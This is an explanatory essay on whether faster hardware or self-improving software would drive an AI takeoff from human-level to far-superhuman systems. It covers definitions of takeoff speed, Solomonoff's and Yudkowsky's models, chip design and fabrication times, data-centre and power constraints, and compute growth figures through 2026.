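# From human-level to far-superhuman AI: whether faster hardware or self-improving software would drive the takeoff

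## The gap between human-level and far-superhuman AI, and what could close it

*Takeoff* is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches a human being to AI far beyond any human ability, and its speed is how long that transition takes. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can. Later writers' guesses about how long takeoff would last range from days to decades.

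There is also disagreement about whether hardware or software would drive the takeoff. The hardware argument is that computers keep getting faster, so AI designers running on them would think faster and design the next, faster computer sooner. The software argument is that programs that do AI research could improve AI programs on machines already in data centres. The answer affects how long it would take to get from human-level to far-superhuman AI, because factories, budgets and research teams move at different paces. This matters because a slower takeoff may leave people time to intervene if the first human-level systems have design flaws, as Sarma (2017) pointed out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

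### Where the interval starts and ends

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Takeoff therefore has two steps. Chalmers expected AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, barring disasters, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. He chose decades to be cautious, but thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess.

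Chalmers's scale assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared across very different systems. He granted that people might deny this and adopted it as a simplification. He also treated speed and intelligence as independent, so an AI that runs a thousand times faster but is otherwise unchanged has not moved up from AI to AI+. Faster chips directly increase speed, so anyone who argues that they would drive a takeoff still needs to explain why faster thinking would lead to better minds.

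Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, went by the clock in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom marked several points along the way: human level, then "crossover", past which most of the further improvement comes from the AI's own work, then the capability of human civilisation as a whole, then strong superintelligence. He also proposed a simple equation for the pace:

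rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that a takeoff would be fast. It helps sort the arguments into those about how much effort AI would add and those about how quickly the easy improvements would run out.

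Where the gap starts depends on how human-level AI is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND publication that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two medians from one 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. According to the blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the forecaster Tom Davidson measures his interval from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, so much of it comes before Chalmers's begins.

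In a 2018 blog post quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by economic output rather than intelligence. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year span before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate for the world economy, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. Christiano's definition depends on the ratio between successive doubling times, rather than on elapsed time as Bostrom's does.

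An example from ancient history shows that Christiano's ratio and Bostrom's clock can lead to very different classifications of the same change. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the ratio to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. He looked for periods in which output doubled without ever having doubled before within a span four times as long. On these estimates, output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never previously doubled in as few as 4,000 years. That is faster than a slow takeoff by Christiano's ratio, even though a change that takes ten centuries is about as slow as anything on Bostrom's list. The case is only an illustration, because estimates for such remote periods are rough and Kokotajlo's page carries a note from May 2020 that a data sheet behind them was temporarily wrong.

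AI could produce the same mismatch. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output, and then dominate it almost at once. A reply to the post considers a case where AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output grows from equalling human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the economy nearly doubled over those four years too, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past double. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, because the economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one.

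If AI output rises tenfold each year instead of tripling, the conclusion reverses. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, after four years in which AI has added only about 12% to the economy. But AI output would still take three years to grow from 1% of human output to ten times human output, which is a moderate pace by Bostrom's definition. The disagreement in the thread is largely about whether AI and human work simply add up. If they are complements, producing more together than the sum of what each produces alone, AI shows up in economic statistics earlier and Christiano's four-year doubling becomes more likely.

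Sarma's remedy was to define takeoff speed as how fast the systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people notice in the world around them. This definition fits Chalmers's levels and Bostrom's use of elapsed time, but it leaves out the only quantity discussed here that statistical offices already measure. The word "slow" can also mislead, because some writers use it for a smooth takeoff without sudden jumps. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

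### Design cycles

A *design cycle* is the time from starting work on a new generation of a machine or program to putting it into use. AI development contains several such cycles, which differ in how their time is split between thinking and waiting.

A new generation of chips takes longer to produce than a new AI model or a software update. Engineers design and verify a chip, a fabrication plant manufactures it, and after testing and packaging it must be installed in servers in a data centre with enough electricity. The whole process takes years, and better design can't eliminate the manufacturing. A frontier training run, the computation that turns data into a developer's most capable new model, can use chips already in place. Researchers try out methods at small scale, prepare the data, and then run the training for weeks or months, followed by more training and testing. A software update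 can take only days. Engineers might change the tools that a finished model can call, or rewrite the code that runs it so that each answer costs less.

A short cycle does not guarantee fast progress, because the gain per cycle may be small. If a chip generation takes two years and doubles performance, performance grows about 41% a year. Weekly software updates that each add 1% would compound to about 68% a year, but only for as long as engineers kept finding another 1% every week.

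*Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubts that faster thought would speed up progress very much, since slower processes would soon hold it back. This is a strong objection to a takeoff that depends on new chips, because building things is slow. It is weaker against software updates, which involve little besides thinking and testing. Training runs fall in between, since an AI researcher might choose the method in an hour and then wait a month for the result.

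### What the word "hardware" covers

*Compute* is the amount of computation available or used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The compute behind AI grows from two sources, though people tend to credit both to "hardware". One is *hardware progress*, where better chips do more computation per dollar or per watt. The other is buying more chips, which doesn't require the chips to improve.

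If a developer doubles its spending on chips while better designs double the computation each dollar buys, its compute quadruples, but only one of the two doublings comes from better designs. Bostrom classed both as hardware but distinguished between them. In the guide's summary, a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying machines, while the machines themselves improve over the longer run. Purchases can jump within a year if money, chips and electricity are available, but they stop when any of those runs short. Better chips have to wait for the next design cycle. An argument that faster machines would design their successors sooner is therefore about hardware progress, and a steep rise in purchases is not evidence for it.

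The third source of progress is *algorithmic progress*, in which better methods or better data reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers once needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level and now need 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled.

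*Effective compute* combines all three sources in one number by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. Some years later, it uses four times as much physical compute for a new model, and its methods are three times as efficient. Effective compute is now 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the original figure. A developer still using base-year methods would need that much physical compute to match the new model.

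| Source of growth | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips bought | 2 | 2 |
| Better chips (hardware progress) | 2 | 4 |
| Better methods or data (algorithmic progress) | 3 | 12 |

The multiplication assumes that better methods help by the same factor at every size of run. Some may help large runs much more than small ones. If so, the factor of 3 is partly a result of the factor of 4, and nobody can cleanly divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a fuller account of algorithmic progress would have to allow for this *scale-dependence*.

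*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" in a second sense, to mean the amount of AI research work that a stock of chips can supply, measured in researcher-equivalents. The two quantities can grow at different rates, because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it by as much.

### Three uses for the same chips

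Developers divide their compute among three uses. *Training compute* produces released models. *Experimental compute* tests ideas, for example in small training runs that compare two methods. *Inference compute* runs finished models, for customers or for the developer's own research.

More chips can be used for training, experiments or inference, but a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and data directly raise the AI's capability. Experimental and inference compute raise it indirectly by helping to improve algorithms, as do human labour and the AI's own capabilities. A developer with thousands of automated researchers might therefore gain little from them if it had no spare chips for their experiments.

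Tadepalli's own model covers only inference compute, because that determines how much work automated researchers can do. He says it leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments. He also warns against treating the number of researchers as a stand-in for their ability. Economists' standard model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. More inference compute makes it possible to run more copies of a model, but some research tasks may be too hard for any of them.

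### Two yardsticks for capability

Compute, physical or effective, is an input. To see what comes out, researchers often use one of two measures.

The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR assembled a set of software and research tasks and measured how long skilled people take to complete them. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Since the tasks come from software and research, a long horizon is weak evidence about ability in fields like law or nursing, but it does bear on whether AI could take over parts of AI development.

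The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. This combined scale can still separate the best models after they answer nearly every question on an individual benchmark correctly. The scores can show that one model is ahead of another, or that the best score is rising faster than it used to, but the points have no natural unit, so a doubled score would not mean doubled ability.

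Cunningham and colleagues describe both measures as common but flawed. A rise in either one may come from more compute or from better algorithms, so neither can identify the source of progress without further evidence. Neither scale has a point that marks AI+ or AI++. A horizon of a month describes work that a skilled person can already do in a month.

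## The argument that faster machines would shorten their own design cycle

A human-level program would finish a year of design work in six months on a computer twice as fast. According to the hardware argument, each new machine would therefore arrive sooner than the last. Chalmers called this a *speed explosion* to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last; either could happen without the other.

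The argument has three premises. A human-level program thinks faster in proportion to the speed of its hardware, each doubling of hardware speed takes a fixed amount of design work, and machines do that work instead of people.

### Early versions

Chalmers credited the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described machine researchers that become more numerous, not faster. The cost of computing was halving every four years or so, and he thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for advances in computer science. Once a machine could do the work of one of them, money could enlarge the field, and a larger field would cut the cost of computing more quickly. He wrote this as two equations:

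dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size. The first equation describes money buying researchers, and the second describes researchers making computing cheaper. Together they give

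dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Here the growth rate of c rises with the square of c, rather than in proportion to c as in ordinary exponential growth, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff estimated that this would take 4.6 years for R = 1, 11.1 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

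Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and thought a hundredfold growth in the community during the 11 years was very likely. He also pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The equations also make the generous assumptions that money turns into working machines without delay and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

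Other early writers used hardware mainly to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because hardware had improved steadily. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁴ operations per second by calculating how much computation a robot needs to match the retina, then scaling up to the whole brain. He blamed AI's decades of slow progress on weak machines, since research budgets had shrunk about as fast as computing had become cheaper.

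In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and also considered progress beyond human level. He argued that even if nobody improved the software, moving the same program to new hardware every 18 months would double its speed each time, so that after 15 years it would think about a thousand times faster. His argument does not require a shrinking design cycle, because human engineers could supply the new chips at their usual pace.

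The version of the argument in which the design cycle shrinks comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in a mailing-list message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduced the essay's opening. Yudkowsky began with computing speed doubling every two years, then changed this to every two years of work, and finally to every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the worker experiences them. Using an estimate of the brain's processing power, he dated the singularity to 2021. Papworth followed this with an old joke that Elvis impersonators, at their current rate of growth, would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

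According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. The hardware had arrived roughly on time. Bostrom noted in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure for the brain, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Chalmers concluded in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software. Hardware trends may therefore be a poor guide to when human-level AI arrives, but this leaves open how fast hardware would improve afterwards.

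### The four-year series

Suppose that machine designers start at human speed and that each doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

To see why the sum is finite, call it S. Everything after the first term is the same series at half size, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. Speed doubles infinitely many times in those four years, so it grows without limit.

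Most of the speedup happens at the end. After three years the machines are only four times as fast as a human. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. The twentieth takes two minutes, in which the machines would have to design a new generation of hardware, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics rule out an infinite series of doublings, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed could still rise far above human levels. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that Good's idea was more about how an explosion begins than how it ends. On this view, the hardware argument needs perhaps only ten quick doublings, which would make the machines about a thousand times faster.

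### Whether faster chips mean faster thought

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion without assuming that faster computers think faster. There is good reason for their caution, since that assumption can lead to extreme conclusions. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers estimated that human-level AI "at electronic speeds" would think a million to 100 million times faster than a person. He imagined his laboratory building such a system at about noon on a Friday and leaving it running over the weekend. Even at the lower speed, it would have had nearly 8,000 years of thinking time by Monday morning.

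But Kuipers's figure compares the speed of electronic circuits with the speed of neurons, and he added that the brain does far more things in parallel than any computer. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain. If a program needs that much computation to think like a person, a computer with exactly that capacity will run it at human speed, even though its circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Running it a million times faster would take 10²³ operations per second.

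Moore's law, the trend behind many of these forecasts, originally described how many components fit on a chip, not how fast the chip runs. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom observed that IBM's next supercomputer would get its power from using many processors at once rather than from dramatically faster ones. He proposed measuring progress by how much computing power a fixed sum buys.

Extra processors speed up a program only where its work can be divided. If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, adding processors can never make the program more than ten times faster, though they can run more copies of it. Hardware progress that adds processors therefore fits Solomonoff's growing population of researchers better than Yudkowsky's ever faster ones, and the four-year series applies only if a larger population also finishes the design work proportionally faster.

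### The part of the cycle that is not thought

Even if the designers' thinking speeds up as much as the hardware does, they still have to wait while someone builds the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a design cycle takes 18 months of thinking and 6 months of physical work, such as manufacturing and installation. If each new generation of hardware doubles the designers' speed, the thinking time halves each cycle, but the physical work still takes 6 months.

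| Cycle | Designers' speed | Thought (months) | Physical work (months) | Cycle length (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 2× | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 4× | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 8× | 2.25 | 6 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 16× | 1.125 | 6 | 7.125 |

The cycle approaches six months but never falls below it, so speed never becomes infinite. It settles into ordinary exponential growth, doubling about every six months instead of every two years. Ten doublings take eight years, compared with just under four in Yudkowsky's series and twenty with no acceleration.

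That is still very fast growth, about fourfold a year, but it depends heavily on the split. If only one month of the 24 were physical work, growth would approach twelve doublings a year, whereas with twelve months of physical work it could never exceed twice the original pace. In this model, the share of the cycle that faster thinking cannot shorten determines the long-run speed of the takeoff.

Kevin Kelly made this point about science in general, objecting that slow processes would hold back fast thought. In a 2008 essay, he used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. His main examples were medical. An AI could read every paper on ageing and still not know how to stop it, because finding out would take experiments, which can't go faster than the cells and bodies being studied.

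One reply is that simulations can replace many experiments. Vinge argued that humans outpace natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of in the world, and that computers could run such trials much faster still. This reply works well for parts of chip design, where engineers already simulate circuits before making them. It works less well for new materials and manufacturing steps, because engineers can only simulate physics they understand and must run experiments to learn the rest.

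Another reply is that AI could reorganise the physical work. It could run many experiments at once, choose more informative ones, or plan a factory so that unfinished chips spend less time in queues. If it kept doing this, and the six months of physical work shrank by 10% every cycle, the physical work across all cycles would total 60 months and the thought 36. Speed would then become infinite again, this time after eight years.

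For this to happen, though, the 10% reductions would have to continue forever. By the hundredth cycle, a factory would have less than eight minutes to make and install a new generation of hardware. Kelly's objection is therefore sound against the infinite series, but it doesn't establish how many quick doublings could come first. Sandberg (2018) found that processing speed was still far from its physical limits, while communication and sensing had already reached theirs. Machines might therefore think much faster without being able to send signals across the world any faster.

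### Whether each doubling takes the same amount of work

Yudkowsky's two subjective years per doubling and Solomonoff's constant A both imply that the next doubling will take no more research than the last. The history of the chip industry contradicts this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping chip density doubling about every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bostrom had noticed the same tendency in the 1990s, when a new chip took about 400 engineers and a modern factory could cost more than $2 billion. He warned that progress might slow once the industry's funding stopped growing.

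An 18-fold increase is less damaging to the hardware argument than it sounds, because it was spread over some twenty doublings. On average, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If this continued while the designers' speed doubled every time, the first doubling would take two years and the second 1.14 years instead of one. Each later doubling would take 57% as long as the one before it, and the whole series would take about 4.7 years instead of four.

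The series stops converging only if the work at least doubles with each doubling of speed. If the work exactly doubles, every cycle takes two years and growth is exponential. If it more than doubles, progress slows down. Software research has a similar threshold. On this measure, chips have stayed far below the threshold. If the thinking required in the earlier 18-and-6-month example grows by 14% with each doubling, ten doublings take about eight and a half years instead of eight, so the fixed physical work matters much more than the growing research burden.

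However, this calculation treats all research effort as thinking that a faster mind could do. Bloom and colleagues derived their researcher numbers from research spending, some of which pays for equipment and trial production. Faster thinking wouldn't pay for a factory or speed up a trial run. If a growing share of the extra effort behind each doubling goes into physical work, the minimum cycle length will rise, and hardware progress could slow even with very fast designers.

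The remaining premise is that machines do the design work themselves. Better tools for human engineers are a weak substitute. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 received sealed computers from 2018. He admitted he couldn't know, since he didn't work at Intel, but he did not believe that chips would start improving ten times faster. The engineers would still think at human speed. Any step that people keep for themselves also limits how short the cycle can get. If human engineers spent two months reviewing each design in the example above, the cycle could never get shorter than eight months.

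### Speed without better thought

Even if all three premises hold well enough for machines to become a thousand times faster, the machines might be no more intelligent, since Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. Vinge illustrated the difference by suggesting that a dog's mind run at very high speed would not arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman" and thought that strong superhumanity would take more than speed.

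The dog example is a good argument against assuming that speed can produce every kind of ability, but it is less relevant to a sped-up engineer, who can already do the work. If a problem takes human engineers fifty years, a thousandfold speed-up would reduce the thinking involved to a few weeks. But a faster human-level mind might still fail, as the dog does, at a problem that no human could solve in any amount of time.

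Chalmers imagined a process that would improve speed and intelligence together. If each generation took two subjective years to design and was twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, and both qualities would grow without limit. Intelligence would increase tenfold in about 25 generations, on whatever scale makes "10% more intelligent" meaningful. With a cycle that can't fall below six months, as in the example above, those 25 generations would take fifteen and a half years. Greater speed would make each generation arrive sooner, but something else would have to produce the 10% gains in intelligence.

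Speed could still overwhelm human institutions, especially if AIs can also be copied. Bostrom pointed out that one AI's skills might be copied directly into another, whereas people have to train each new expert from the beginning. Solomonoff argued that one large machine would also achieve more than the same computing power divided among separate minds, because its parts could share ideas in full detail instead of putting them into words. He imagined a research community a hundred times larger than today's producing a century of inventions in one year, with aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers arriving together.

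If a government allowed 60 days for public comments on a new rule, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would have the equivalent of more than 16 years to prepare its response. A one-month experiment would feel to the machine like eight years of waiting, and it would have much less new data for each subjective day of thought. Sandberg warned that fast decisions might be worse for this reason, and that people could lose control of processes too quick for them to follow.

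## How long a generation of hardware takes

An AI chip spends about six months in factories, close to the time assumed for physical work in the 24-month example above. But a new design may have to go through the factory more than once, and the finished chips need a building and a power supply.

### From design to finished chip

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Its designers begin with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have and how data will move between them. They describe the chip in code, and verification engineers simulate it to look for mistakes. Next, engineers use software to lay out every component and wire on the silicon. At *tape-out*, the designers send the finished layout to the manufacturer, which makes the masks, or stencils, for printing the circuit.

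Chip companies seldom publish how long all this takes. Google developed its first accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), unusually quickly. Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2017 that Google designed, verified, built and installed it in 15 months, which leaves less than a year for the design. The TPU was much simpler than today's chips and could only run models that were already trained.

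Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, releases a new family about every two years. Epoch AI estimates that H100 chips first sold in the third quarter of 2022 and Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024. The next family, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. Different teams work on successive generations at the same time, so a family can take longer to design than the two years between releases.

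Faster thinking would save the most time in design. Part of verification is waiting for simulations, which faster computers would shorten. Better thinking could also prevent mistakes that waste factory time. In 2024 Nvidia had to change a Blackwell mask because too many of the chips were defective, and large shipments were delayed until near the end of the year.

The factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon with room for dozens of large AI chips. Machines repeatedly add layers of material, print patterns on them and etch parts away. According to the trade publication EMSNow, this takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 for advanced processes. Epoch AI assumes roughly another ten weeks between a finished wafer and a sold chip. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks. Final tests and *packaging*, which joins the processor to its memory, take about eight more. An advanced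 chip therefore takes about 24 to 30 weeks in total.

Some of that time is spent waiting between machines, which better scheduling could reduce. The rest depends on how fast the equipment works. A new manufacturing process adds a further delay of around 24 weeks, according to EMSNow, while engineers increase output and the share of chips that work. A cleverer engineer might need fewer experiments but would still have to wait for each batch of wafers.

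If test chips go through the factory before mass production begins, the two passes take about a year. Companies can overlap them by starting production early, at the risk of having to throw the chips away. Without overlap, a 24-month cycle would contain twelve months of physical work instead of six.

### Factories, data centres and power

Chipmakers can often make a better chip in an existing factory, but making many more chips eventually requires new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, needs two to three years to build one, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there are "no shortcuts," in remarks reproduced by SemiWiki. Getting to mass production takes another one to two years, according to Focus Taiwan, so chips may not arrive in volume until three to five years after a decision to expand.

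Data centres take less time to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity, about the output of a large nuclear plant. The lower figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, and it proved too optimistic. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026 and four other sites to reach one by July. But Colossus 2 was still at about 946 megawatts in September, when Epoch ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation.

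Chips also can't run until the building is ready. Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operation, to fit out the interior, install racks of servers and connect the network.

Power can take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article on the construction boom, reports that transmission lines take about a decade and that the waiting list for gas turbines extends into the early 2030s. Engineering studies and permits take up much of the wait for a grid connection. AI could do the studies faster, but regulators and landowners would still have to agree.

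| Step | Typical time | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, verification and layout | Often more than a year | Most of it, apart from simulation time |
| Wafer processing | 14–20 weeks | Queues between machines |
| Wafer testing, packaging and final tests | About 10 weeks | Little |
| Fitting out a finished data-centre building | About 5 months | Planning and scheduling |
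| Building a data centre to one gigawatt | 1–3.6 years | Planning and scheduling |
| Building a chip factory and starting mass production | 3–5 years | Planning and process improvements |
| Connecting a new American power project | About 5 years | Studies and paperwork |

### Better chips and more chips

Epoch AI adds up the computing power of different chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. Epoch AI estimates that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months.

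Growth has since slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The seven-month figure for the stock still includes that rush. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

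Chips themselves improve more slowly than the stock grows. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. In a separate analysis of chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found a faster rise of about 49% a year (with statistical uncertainty from 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

The faster estimate is based on the chips customers bought, so it jumps when they switch to a new generation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers moved to Blackwell. The estimate also makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap, because it counts what those companies pay their manufacturing partners instead of a market price. It covers only three years and one big change of generation, so the older estimate of a 2.5-year doubling is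 probably a safer guide to the long run.

Some earlier gains came from using fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the calculations a chip can do per second, and the formats used in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. The 49% estimate does not depend on these gains, because its measure of performance multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each.

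Epoch AI's quarterly figures can also be used to separate the effects of better chips and larger purchases. The table sums them by year, with spending adjusted for inflation.

| Change | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0× | 2.4× | 11.9× |

Over the two years, the amount of computing power customers bought doubled about 3.6 times. About 1.2 of those doublings came from better performance per dollar, and the other 2.3 or so came from higher spending, so hardware progress accounts for roughly a third of the growth. Its share was about 15% in the first year, when customers were buying more of the same H100s, and 57% in the second, when they moved to Blackwell. Some of what counts here as hardware progress is lower prices for the same chip, since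 the H100 fell from about $30,000 to $26,000.

Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in computing power when we count chips instead of dollars, because newer chips are more expensive as well as more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also be growing about 1.6-fold, so better chips and more chips each contribute about half. The balance can change from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore only about a fifth more powerful.

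The hardware argument depends on how fast annual purchases of computing power would grow if spending stopped growing. They would double every 1.7 to 2.5 years instead of every nine months.

### Shortages in 2026

The supply chain has run short of different parts at different times. Packaging was short in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC expanded its packaging from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. By late 2025 the scarcest part was probably *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to the processor. A senior executive at Micron, one of the three main suppliers, called the gap between demand and supply the largest in his 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early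 2024 and late 2025.

Processor wafers at first looked less scarce than memory and packaging. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for new factories, but they could get little more memory or packaging that way.

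By April 2026, though, wafers were in short supply too. TSMC usually stops adding capacity for a manufacturing process once it reaches a target, but it made an exception for its 3-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). Volume production from the new capacity should begin in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecast that supply would stay tight for about three years.

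Rental prices reflect the shortage. A chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites two market analyses in which the rental price of an H100 had risen.

Electricity demand grows with chip purchases because efficiency improves more slowly than sales. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, an improvement of about a third each year. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips will need nearly twice as much electricity as the previous year's. In Ohio, the utility AEP paused new data-centre connections because it could not keep up with requests.

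Local opposition can stop a project even where power is available. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes in the United States, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Money may be another limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

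### What AI has contributed to chip design

Google's best-known use of AI in chip design is also the most disputed. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a program, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. It places them one at a time and is scored on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. Over many attempts, it learns to produce higher-scoring layouts. The paper reported that within six hours the program produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

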